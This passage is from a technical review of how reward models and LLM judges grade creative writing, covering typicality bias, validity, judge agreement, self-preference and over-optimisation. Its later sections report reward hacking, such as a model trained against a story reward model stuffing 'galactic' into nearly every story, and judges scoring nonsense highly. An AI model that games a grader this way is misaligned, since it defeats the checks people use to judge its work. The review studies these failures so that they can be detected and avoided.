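To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so any difference in helpfulness had to come from something other than correctness. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an α of 0.57 means that if the base model assigns one answer's tokens 1.65 times the probability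 of the other's on average, people will prefer that answer about 57% of the time.

The result is convincing evidence that these raters preferred more predictable answers, but the cause is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing is often predictable, so some of what the equation treats as bias could be a sound judgment of quality. HelpSteer also consists of chatbot answers, not fiction. The negative correlations with perplexity in Tutone and colleagues' study suggest a similar preference in stories, and the Infinity-Chat ratings also rose with predictability. Those correlations are fairly weak, however, and their cause is uncertain for the same reason.

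Zhang and colleagues then derive what happens when developers train a model to maximise this reward, with a penalty of strength β that keeps it close to the base model. The trained model's probabilities become:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and only the power γ changes their shares. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 10%, and γ is 2. Squaring the shares and rescaling them to total 100% gives 78%, 20% and 2%, so the most common metaphor becomes even more common although nobody thinks it is better.

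However, the measured α can't go straight into this formula, because the HelpSteer test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a metaphor of 20 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals about 0.03 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ would be about 1.3 instead of 6.7, and the river's share would rise from 60% to only 66%. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explains most of the loss of variety in training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that such a loss isn't inevitable, since some models vary their answers more than their target data does.

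Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask a model for several answers and the probability of each. In their creative-writing tests, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when the model was asked for one at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for all the answers at once. Both methods are meant to recover the variety of the base model, which learned from existing text. A user might get the thief and the weaver as well as the river, but other writers have already used all three.

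### Whether models converge on the same ideas

A grader that sees one answer at a time can reward many models for giving the same answer. Jiang and colleagues claim that models do converge on similar answers, an effect they call the Artificial Hivemind. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When plotted, the answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

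For comparison, answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy. Any two sensible answers about time will look similar compared with an answer about time and one about phone cases, because they share a subject. Jiang and colleagues also say in the current version of their paper that this range only illustrates the scale and isn't a matched baseline.

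For a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between answers from the original study that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They separated the ideas by clustering the embeddings and, as a check, by having a language model label the ideas. The typical similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with the model's labels. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8, so a high similarity doesn't prove that two answers share an idea.

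Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. This ratio is rough because the chart behind the 61.2% seems to show averages for each request, not individual pairs.

The labels are more informative than the similarities. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors mentioned a river. So did 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. Only 3.3% of the original answers mentioned weavers, and the rest mentioned many different things. The two groups in the original plot were therefore misleading, but the models used the river even more often than the plot suggested. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the Hivemind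 claim, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics in the reanalysis.

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river metaphor goes back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether models have narrowed the range of ideas. That question matters less for measuring originality, because an idea that appears in four out of five answers is common whether people or models repeat it.

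The reanalysis also shows how an embedding measure can exaggerate a change in ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the wording seems to have changed much more than the ideas. Averaged over the 12 topics, the number of directions in which the answers spread through the embedding space rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. However, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%.

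### What a grader must be shown

To judge a work's originality, a grader needs earlier works to compare it with. For a metaphor about time, these could be published metaphors on the subject and other answers to the same request. The other answers would show that language models often compare time to a river, but not that an image they rarely use comes from a famous poem. The published metaphors might not include a phrase that chatbots started repeating last month.

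A program that measures originality by comparing a work with others should use only older works, so that later imitations don't count against the work. It has to search by idea as well as by wording, or it will miss a familiar plot told in new words. Matching ideas is harder for stories than for metaphors. A language model can label what a metaphor about time compares time to, but a story may have a familiar plot, an unusual narrator and a new form. A grader would have to compare each of these separately, and someone would have to decide how much each one counts.

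An ordinary reward model gets only the prompt and the response. Its parameters may encode some of what was common in its training data, which could help it recognise old clichés, but they don't update as new text appears. Retraining would help only if the people who supplied the labels knew what was common, so they should see the earlier works too. They should also judge separately whether the work succeeds, because otherwise a grader could learn to reward writing that is unusual but bad.

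Researchers could test a grader that judges originality against a comparison set by giving it the same text with different sets. The originality mark should fall when the set contains the same idea in different words, and stay about the same when the set contains equally good works on the same subject with different ideas. The quality mark shouldn't change much in either case.

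## What a grader's score can be taken to mean

When a reward model gives the shower story 1.3 and the asylum story 0.4, interpreting those scores to mean that the shower story is better written requires evidence beyond the scores themselves. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure intelligence or anxiety, since they can't compare a score with the trait itself. Their theory of validity is about how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended quality, and it also applies to graders of creative writing.

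### From a score to a claim about quality

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl use the word "construct" for a trait that nobody can observe directly. A theory of the construct predicts how a good measure of it should behave. An anxiety score, for example, should be higher before an exam than after it, and it shouldn't depend on how fast people read. Each prediction that comes true supports reading the score as a measure of anxiety, while a failed one means something is wrong with the test or the theory. Writing quality is also a construct. A score that measures it should fall if someone deletes the last sentence of the shower story, and stay about the same if someone changes the shampoo to soap.

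Samuel Messick argued in his 1989 chapter *Validity* that validity is a property of how a test's scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A word count, for example, is a valid measure of a story's length but not of its wit. Messick also named two ways an interpretation can fail, and a single grader can have both faults. The test may leave out part of the construct, the quality it is meant to measure, as a rubric for twist endings does if it doesn't cover the clues that set up the twist. Or the scores may vary with something outside the construct, such as length.

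Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), recommends writing out the whole argument as a chain of steps and looking for the weakest. Suppose the editor of a magazine of very short fiction wants a grader to shortlist submissions. Starting from a story's score, the editor assumes that the story would score about the same if graded again, that the magazine's readers would like high-scoring stories more, and that it is therefore safe to read only the top fifty. Each step needs separate evidence. For example, getting identical scores every time would support the first assumption but would not show that readers prefer the high-scoring stories.

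### Agreement between graders

A program that counts words gives a story the same score every time, and in practice so does a scalar reward model. LLM judges' scores vary more from run to run, so researchers often check whether several judges agree. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for a method that makes a model's answers more varied by giving it a different standing instruction each time. Gemini 3 Flash and four OpenAI models judged a small Qwen model's answers to 95 open-ended requests, with ten answers per request. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored each answer for quality and novelty, and each set of ten for diversity.

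The table shows agreement among all five judges as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. The last two columns show the average agreement between pairs of judges, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

| Scored for | All five judges (alpha) | All five within one point | Gemini with an OpenAI model (kappa) | Two OpenAI models (kappa) |
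|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.59 | 53% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Novelty | 0.65 | 63% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Diversity | 0.39 | 39% | 0.28 | 0.51 |

Judges agreed moderately on quality and novelty. When two judges compared two answers to the same request, they rarely had opposite preferences (at most 8.4% of the time for quality and 6.1% for novelty), although many of the other comparisons were ties. Agreement may have been highest on novelty because the judges had something to compare each answer with. The study defines novelty as distance from ten ordinary answers by the same model, which is much narrower than being new to the world.

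The diversity scores show how much the choice of judges matters. The OpenAI models agreed with one another far more closely than any of them agreed with Gemini, which gave scores 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average. A panel of OpenAI models alone would have looked fairly reliable. Gemini may be wrong, or the OpenAI models may share a mistake, and we can't tell which from the scores. Chen and colleagues caution that agreement among LLM judges shows consistency, not correctness.

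Judges can agree because they make the same errors. Suppose 60% of the variation in each judge's scores is shared by all the judges and 40% is independent noise, so that any two judges' scores correlate at 0.6. If the shared part is entirely quality, one judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.77, and the average of five judges' scores correlates at 0.94. Now suppose only a third of the shared part is quality and the rest is a preference for ornate prose, unrelated to quality. The judges' scores still correlate with each other at 0.6, but one judge's scores correlate with quality at only 0.45, and the average of five at 0.54. Even the average of a thousand such judges' scores would correlate with quality at less than 0.58, because averaging reduces the independent noise but not the shared preference.

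Language models can easily acquire the same preferences, since they learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's output. The study by Ismayilzada and colleagues shows the danger, because its LLM judges agreed with one another most closely and with the experts least. Human panels can also share errors, but a panel of people with different backgrounds probably shares fewer.

Comparing different methods of measurement is more informative than adding judges of the same kind. Chen and colleagues also measured diversity and novelty with embedding distance and with overlapping word sequences, over 58,090 answers from 60 combinations of model, dataset and generation method. Each measure ranked the 60 combinations almost identically on two random halves of the prompts, but the three measures of diversity correlated with one another at only 0.55 to 0.67. Noise can't explain correlations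 that low between such stable averages, so the three must be measuring partly different things.

For novelty, the judge and embedding distance correlated at 0.91 across the 60 combinations. This slightly overstates their agreement, because 12 of the combinations were the ordinary sampling that supplied the reference answers, which both measures were bound to rate as the least novel. Among ten answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.38, perhaps partly because single scores are noisier than averages. Whatever the cause, Messick's point about uses applies, since the same novelty score could be good enough for comparing two generation methods but too weak for choosing the most novel of ten drafts.

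### Transfer to other texts and readers

A grader that has learned something general about good writing should still work on pairs from a new source. Fein and colleagues' best reward model, which reached 78% on LitBench, did much worse on most of the Writing Quality benchmark.

| Collection | Who wrote the texts | Length in words | Correct judgments | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A person and an AI model | 200–400 | 563 of 1,122 | 50.2 |
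| Style Mimic | Two people | 200–400 | 201 of 301 | 66.8 |
| LAMP test set | AI models, some edited by a writer | 200–400 | 578 of 1,210 | 47.8 |
| TTCW stories | People and AI models | 1,500–3,000 | 68 of 144 | 47.2 |
| LM Arena | Two AI models | 200–2,500 | 1,053 of 1,959 | 53.8 |

On Synthetic Mirror, the LAMP test set and the TTCW stories, the results are consistent with guessing. The LM Arena result is better than guessing, but by too little to be useful. Style Mimic contains only about 150 distinct pairs, but a score of 66.8% would still be very unlikely by guessing.

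Differences between the texts are one possible explanation. LitBench contains only stories by people, and Fein and colleagues point out that the benchmark consists largely of text generated by language models. The model's training data would therefore have had no examples of how a published paragraph differs from a machine's imitation of it. Many of the TTCW stories are also longer than anything in LitBench.

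Another possibility is that the judges had different tastes. Professional writers and writing teachers ranked the LAMP paragraphs and the TTCW stories, and they may dislike what r/WritingPrompts users enjoy. Or the labels may reflect different qualities. LAMP pairs usually share a plot, so a model that had learned to recognise a good premise or a clever twist could not use that to choose between the two paragraphs.

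Style Mimic is evidence against either of these being the full explanation. Its labels assume that an award-winning author writes better than a student, so they hardly reflect Reddit users' tastes. The student also worked from a detailed summary of the author's passage, so the two texts differ mainly in their prose. The reward model still did well on Style Mimic, but it did badly on LM Arena, where the labels come from ordinary users whose tastes might be closer to the forum's. Crowd workers also agreed with its rankings of AI stories only 56.4% of the time. The presence of machine text is therefore the best single explanation, although one small collection with assumed labels can't prove it.

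OpenAI's o1 and o3, GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt and the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) all scored between 67% and 69% on Style Mimic, which is also odd for such different graders. They may all rely on one cue that distinguishes authors' writing from students' in about two thirds of the pairs. Comparing which pairs each grader gets right would show whether they do.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could show the same AI stories to forum users and to professional writers, then have both groups compare human stories. Running the WQRM on LitBench would also help, since that would test it on amateur stories written by people.

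A rubric can be applied to a new genre without retraining, which makes it easy to miss when its criteria don't suit that genre. For example, a rubric with a question about sensory detail will still produce a score for a story told entirely in text messages, even if that score has nothing to do with how good the story is.

### Length, machine prose and the author's name

Some traits are easier to detect than quality and tend to accompany it in a given set of texts. Length is the best known. A grader can favour longer stories even on pairs balanced for length, like LitBench's. If it is right on 90% of the pairs in which readers preferred the longer story and 66% of those in which they preferred the shorter one, its overall accuracy is still 78%. Reporting the two figures separately would reveal the problem without further testing.

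*Modeling Creativity* (2014) describes a program that scored people's answers on a creativity test, giving more weight to their number and length than to their originality. The program also couldn't check whether an answer made sense. Long, nonsensical sentences therefore got high scores, and generating them was the easiest way to beat the human participants.

A likely reason for GPT-4o's score of 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror is self-preference, a language model's tendency to grade its own or similar models' text above human text. Adding five examples to its prompt raised the score to 39.5%, which is still worse than guessing. In one comparison, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave a language model a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux about a dinner with her father in Tours, along with an AI version of the scene. Ernaux reports the meal and the resentment flatly, while the AI version's narrator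 explains that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred the AI version for its emotional depth and called Ernaux's descriptions literal.

The judge may have made that choice because it favours prose that explains feelings, which language models often write, without recognising the text as machine-written. Distinguishing this preference from recognition would require pairs of texts that readers consider equally good and equally explicit about feelings. If a model still favoured its own text over another model's, that would be self-preference in the narrow sense.

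Being told who wrote a text has a separate effect, in the opposite direction. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the styles, from a sonnet to Cockney, and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the anecdote in each. Then 556 people and 13 language models picked the passage that better matched the style. Some saw no author labels, some saw true labels and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often they picked GPT-4's passage.

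| Who chose | No labels (%) | True labels (%) | Swapped labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| Language models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |

The passages were the same throughout, so only the labels can explain the differences between columns. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3, with all 13 models shifting in the same direction. A judge could reasonably treat Queneau's name as evidence, since he invented the exercises, but the models shifted by a similar amount when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

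Without labels, the models were evenly split, so this experiment shows no general preference for machine text. The models were asked about matching a style, though, and a judge asked about overall quality might behave differently. They also date from mid-2025 or earlier. The practical lesson is to remove names and any mention of AI from what an LLM judge reads. An ordinary reward model has no separate input for the author, but a byline left in the text could affect its score too.

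### Grading prose or detecting machines

The WQRM learned from AI drafts and professional edits of them, so it could have learned to detect machine text and score it low. This can be checked because Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on their benchmark. They counted the text that Pangram rated less machine-like as its choice for the better one. The table compares Pangram's accuracy with that of the WQRM and of a Llama model trained on the same edited paragraphs, with explanations added to its training input.

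| Collection | AI detector (%) | WQRM (%) | Llama version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| TTCW stories | 72.6 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| LAMP test set | 56.5 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Style Mimic | 47.3 | 67.3 | 43.0 |
| LM Arena | 48.4 | 51.0 | 52.8 |

The WQRM's near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror is no evidence that it can judge prose, because a program that doesn't measure quality did just as well. The TTCW result is only a little more informative. TTCW's 12 groups of four stories form 72 pairs. Half compare a *New Yorker* story with an AI story, and half compare two AI stories. The WQRM got 58 pairs right. If those include all 36 *New Yorker* pairs, it got 22 of the 36 AI pairs right, and guessing would get about 18.

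The LAMP test set is better evidence. The WQRM beat the detector by 16 points there, so its scores must depend on something besides machine authorship, even if that is mostly the habits of the editors who supplied its training data. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, the WQRM beat the detector by 20 points.

The Llama version makes the Style Mimic result harder to interpret. It matched the WQRM on every collection containing machine text, but on the human pairs it chose the student over the award-winning author more than half the time. Five other Llama versions that scored between 88% and 100% on Synthetic Mirror scored between 36% and 54% on Style Mimic. Training on these edits therefore doesn't reliably teach a model to rank human prose. This might be because writing students made the edits, so a grader trained on them could learn to favor the way such students write. That can't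 fully explain the result, since Skywork, a general reward model that wasn't trained on the edits, chose the author only 34% of the time.

The LitBench model has the opposite profile. It can't distinguish published prose from an AI imitation, but it matches the WQRM on Style Mimic. An average over all five collections doesn't show this difference, which would matter a lot to an editor whose submissions all come from people.

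If the AI stories in a set really are worse, a grader can reasonably treat authorship as a clue to quality. But the clue stops working once a model writes well, and relying on it is unfair to people whose style resembles a model's. Researchers can control for authorship by reporting the grader's accuracy separately for pairs of human texts, pairs of AI texts and mixed pairs.

### Response to damaged text

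Every test described so far relies on someone's labels. A grader can also be tested without labels by making a text clearly worse and checking that its score falls. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, ran such a test on OpenAI's models, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star.

Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4 by asking them to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He began with a plain text of three short sentences, in which a man out walking in the rain notices a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeated the ratings many times. The most extreme versions were almost pure nonsense, with phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void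 beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on.

The research had not been peer-reviewed when The Star reported it. The report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. The plain text is also a weak baseline, because a reader could fairly give it 3 out of 10 and might give a mildly atmospheric version 5. The extreme versions are a better test, and the finding would be stronger if people had rated the same texts. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, doubted that people are so different from the models. He still thought the weakness could be exploited where there is little human oversight, for instance at journals that use language models to review submissions.

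The report contains no reply from OpenAI. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and later noticed that GPT's responses described some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He inferred that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If so, the model could pass his original test but still fail on new nonsense.

Older models seem to have had a related weakness. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) had models rate the depth of sentences on a five-point scale. Some prompts reused the instructions written for human raters. Others defined "profound" and gave examples of empty sentences, such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity". These prompts explained that the words meant nothing together.

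A rubric's wording can lead to the same failure. Modarres and colleagues revised their criteria partly to keep them from overlapping. Their revised rubric gives a sentence the top mark for originality if it has no recognisable cliché and combines words in a surprising way. This is easier to separate from elaboration or emotion than a broad question about novel ideas would be. But Heilig's nonsense could also meet this definition, so the rubric needs another criterion for whether the sentence makes sense, and a way of combining marks that keeps a high mark for originality from making up for a low mark for sense.

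Simple programs do even worse. Shuffling every word of the shower story leaves its word count unchanged, and a check for stock phrases would flag nothing. A learned grader might detect the shuffling but miss subtler damage, such as the loss of the echo that prepares for the ending. Testers therefore need several kinds of damage, and some harmless changes for comparison. If replacing shampoo with soap changes the score as much as deleting the ending does, the score isn't tracking the ending.

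### Checks before relying on a grader

The magazine editor can run most of these tests on a modest budget. Past submissions are the most useful material because the grader will have to judge texts like them. The editor could remove the writers' names, form 200 pairs of stories, and have three of the magazine's readers choose between the stories in each pair. If the grader agrees with the majority on 65% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points. With 50 pairs, it would be 13 points, so the grader's true agreement rate could be little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

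To interpret that 65%, the editor should work out the highest accuracy a grader could reach given how often the three readers disagree, and score some simple alternatives on the same pairs, including always choosing the longer story, an AI detector and a current language model with a one-line prompt. A grader that can't beat these alternatives isn't worth using. The editor should also check accuracy by story length and, where known, by whether a person or a machine wrote each story. If the grader is an LLM judge, the editor can reverse the order of the stories, reword the instructions and add false bylines to see how many verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the writing.

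For the damage test, the editor could take 30 stories that the readers admired and make several versions of each. One version might omit a crucial clue, another might put the middle paragraphs out of order, and a third might add a paragraph of grand-sounding nonsense. A fourth would change only a character's name. The grader should score the original higher than each damaged version nearly every time, and score the renamed version about the same as the original.

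A grader that fails some of these checks may still be safe to use for a smaller job. If it misranks close pairs but reliably detects incoherent stories, the editor could use it to set aside the lowest-scoring tenth of submissions and leave the shortlist to people. Someone should then read a random sample of the rejected stories to check for good ones. The editor should repeat the checks whenever the model behind the grader changes, using newly damaged stories that have never appeared online.

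## Training and selecting outputs with a grader

A grader that is good enough for ranking existing stories can still be a bad one for selecting a model's drafts or training the model. The magazine editor's grader ranks stories that people have already written, and its scores don't change those stories. A grader's errors matter more when it selects among a model's drafts, because the draft with the highest score is often one that the grader has overrated. They matter even more in training, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including kinds of text that nobody used when testing the grader.

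### Choosing the best of many drafts

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n drafts, a grader scores them and the user sees only the top one. Suppose the drafts' quality and scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. The grader would then pick the better of two random drafts about 60% of the time. With 100 drafts, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The expected quality of that draft is only 0.3 × 2.5, or about 0.75 standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.5 for a perfect grader.

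Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If a score is quality plus independent noise, the expected quality of a draft is

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the noise in them has about ten times the variance of the quality, so a very high score is mostly luck. The table shows the effect of more drafts and of a better grader, in standard deviations above average.

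| Drafts | Top score | Expected quality, correlation 0.3 | Expected quality, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

Ten drafts and the better grader give nearly the same quality as a thousand drafts and the weaker one.

The expected quality never falls in this table, however many drafts the model writes. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise can make selection disappointing but not harmful, so any decline must have another cause. They think the main cause is that scores track quality less closely in unusual text. For example, a reward model might learn from forum stories that a late reveal goes with more votes. That may be true of stories with one reveal or none, but the model could then give an even higher score to a story with six, although most readers would lose patience with it.

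### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a grader's score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. To measure this cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They used each small model either to choose among as many as 60,000 drafts or to train a GPT-3 model by reinforcement learning. The small model's scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

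The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the distribution of outputs moves away from the original model's. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the grader's errors pull it back down. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-n reaches its peak at about 1,400 drafts, and 100 drafts already give 94% of the maximum gain.

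Larger reward models and more labels made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than guessing. A KL penalty, which lowers the writing model's reward as it moves away from its starting point, had the same effect on quality as stopping the training early. These results are from 2022 and cover general instructions, and the gold standard was itself a model.

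*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then measured the largest gain from using each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 responses. This gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 helps slightly more than going from 6,000 to 60,000. The pattern held even when noise flipped a third of the labels. But the prompts covered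 coding, maths and other general topics, and the researchers did not test human preferences or use the reward models to train another model.

### What happens to stories

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* shows a similar decline in fiction. Its researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on LitBench's prompts, with LitBench's reward model as the only source of reward. At checkpoints, another language model, GLM 5.2, scored 96 new stories on the 22 criteria of a creative-writing benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising.

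By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The model also writes reasoning before each story, which the reward model never scored, and the share of this reasoning that named the forum r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%. No people read the stories, so the size of the drop in quality depends on GLM 5.2's judgment, but anyone can count the stories that contain "galactic".

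A small preference is enough to cause such a collapse. In the idealised form of training that Aouad and colleagues simulate, each response's probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β now stands for how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose 1% of a model's stories are set in space, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than the rest, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means that about 62% of readers would prefer them. If β is 10, the odds of a space story grow 148 times, and space stories become 60% of the output. Typicality bias would add to this effect where the favoured theme was already common.

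### Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues designed Writing-Zero to resist this kind of exploitation. Its grader, a generative reward model, critiques two texts before scoring them. They first trained it to imitate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's critiques of 500 pairs, keeping only pairs on which Claude agreed with the human label whichever text came first. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 writing pairs, rewarding it for scoring the preferred text higher and giving the full reward only if the gap was at least two points.

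The writing model starts as Qwen3-32B-Base, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. For each request, it writes several drafts, say 16, and a program picks one at random as the reference. The grader compares each draft with the reference. A draft that scores higher gets a reward of +1 and any other gets −1, and training makes the drafts with +1 more likely. If 13 or more of the 16 get the same reward, the program drops the request, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

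Since the reference is always one of the model's current drafts, the standard rises as the model improves. The ±1 reward also limits what the model can gain from a flaw in the grader, because a draft with an extremely high score earns no more than one that narrowly beats the reference.

The researchers trained a second model, Writing-R1, in the same way, starting from a version already trained on example responses. For comparison, they also trained both starting models with a scalar reward model and GRPO. The table gives scores on WritingBench and on the researchers' own set of 211 requests. Another reward model, trained on people's preferences on those 211 requests, graded the responses to them.

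| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | Own requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base | Scalar grader | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Pairwise grader (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Trained on examples | None further | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Trained on examples | Scalar grader | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Trained on examples | Pairwise grader (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Jia and colleagues report that the base model trained with the scalar grader wrote largely unreadable gibberish, yet it got the highest WritingBench score in the table. The scalar grader had also been more accurate than the pairwise grader on human-labelled pairs of creative and cultural writing (64.7% against 57.5%). It was still the worse grader to train against, although the training algorithm changed along with the grader and may explain part of the result.

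People compared Writing-R1 with its alternatives on 166 requests. They found it better than its starting model on 47, worse on 13 and about the same on 106. Against the model trained with the scalar grader, it was better on 28, worse on 18 and the same on 120, a difference that could easily be chance. These comparisons confirm that the training helped, but not that the pairwise grader was the reason. People did not judge Writing-Zero, where the automatic scores differ most.

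### The storytelling reward model

*Rewarding Creativity* (January 2026) describes a system that continues a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline. Its grader compares two continuations and explains its choice. The researchers began with more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders and explained its verdicts. The grader learned to imitate the roughly 1,400 explanations whose verdicts were consistent and matched the screenwriters' labels. It was then trained on the remaining pairs and on further pairs where several language models agreed about which continuation was better.

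The writing model is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been further trained on about 30 billion tokens of story text. It was fine-tuned on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each paired with an outline and character profiles that language models had written from the excerpt, and then trained with reinforcement learning. As in Writing-Zero, one draft serves as the reference, and each of the others receives a reward of +1 or −1.

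The training also weighted these rewards by how certain the model was of its word choices. It multiplied rewards for confident failures and uncertain successes by 1.5, and rewards for confident successes by 0.5. In human comparisons, this version beat one with equal weights 58.9% of the time.

People compared the finished model's stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. The finished model beat the version it was trained from on 72.4% of the prompts and lost on 17.5%, with ties on the rest. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model of 2025, it won on 59.1% and lost on 25.4%.

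Its comparisons with scalar rewards are more useful for judging the grader. The table sets them beside those from Writing-Zero.

| Comparison with scalar-reward training | What differed | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero | Grader and algorithm | A reward model | 3.84 against 2.83 |
| Writing-R1 | Grader and algorithm | People | 28 wins, 18 losses, 120 ties |
| Storytelling model, standard training | Grader and reward weighting | People | 66.8% wins, 20.9% losses |
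| Storytelling model, matched training | Grader only | People | 62.7% wins |

Only the last comparison is controlled. The researchers conclude from it that the generative grader's detailed reasoning helps in ways that its accuracy at predicting preferences doesn't explain. But the scalar grader was barely better than guessing on the screenwriters' test pairs and much less accurate than the generative one, so it should train a worse writer even if the reasoning has no separate benefit. Separating the two explanations would require a scalar grader with accuracy similar to the generative one's.

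Neither system was compared with one trained on a rubric or any other rule-based reward, so we can't tell from them whether a learned grader is a better target than stated criteria. The closest evidence is Ye and Benton's experiment, in which graders fine-tuned on an expert's critiques did much better than written rubrics, but the expert was a language model.

### How models exploit different graders

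*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases, and noise. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by exploiting a bias, and which bias it exploits depends on the grader.

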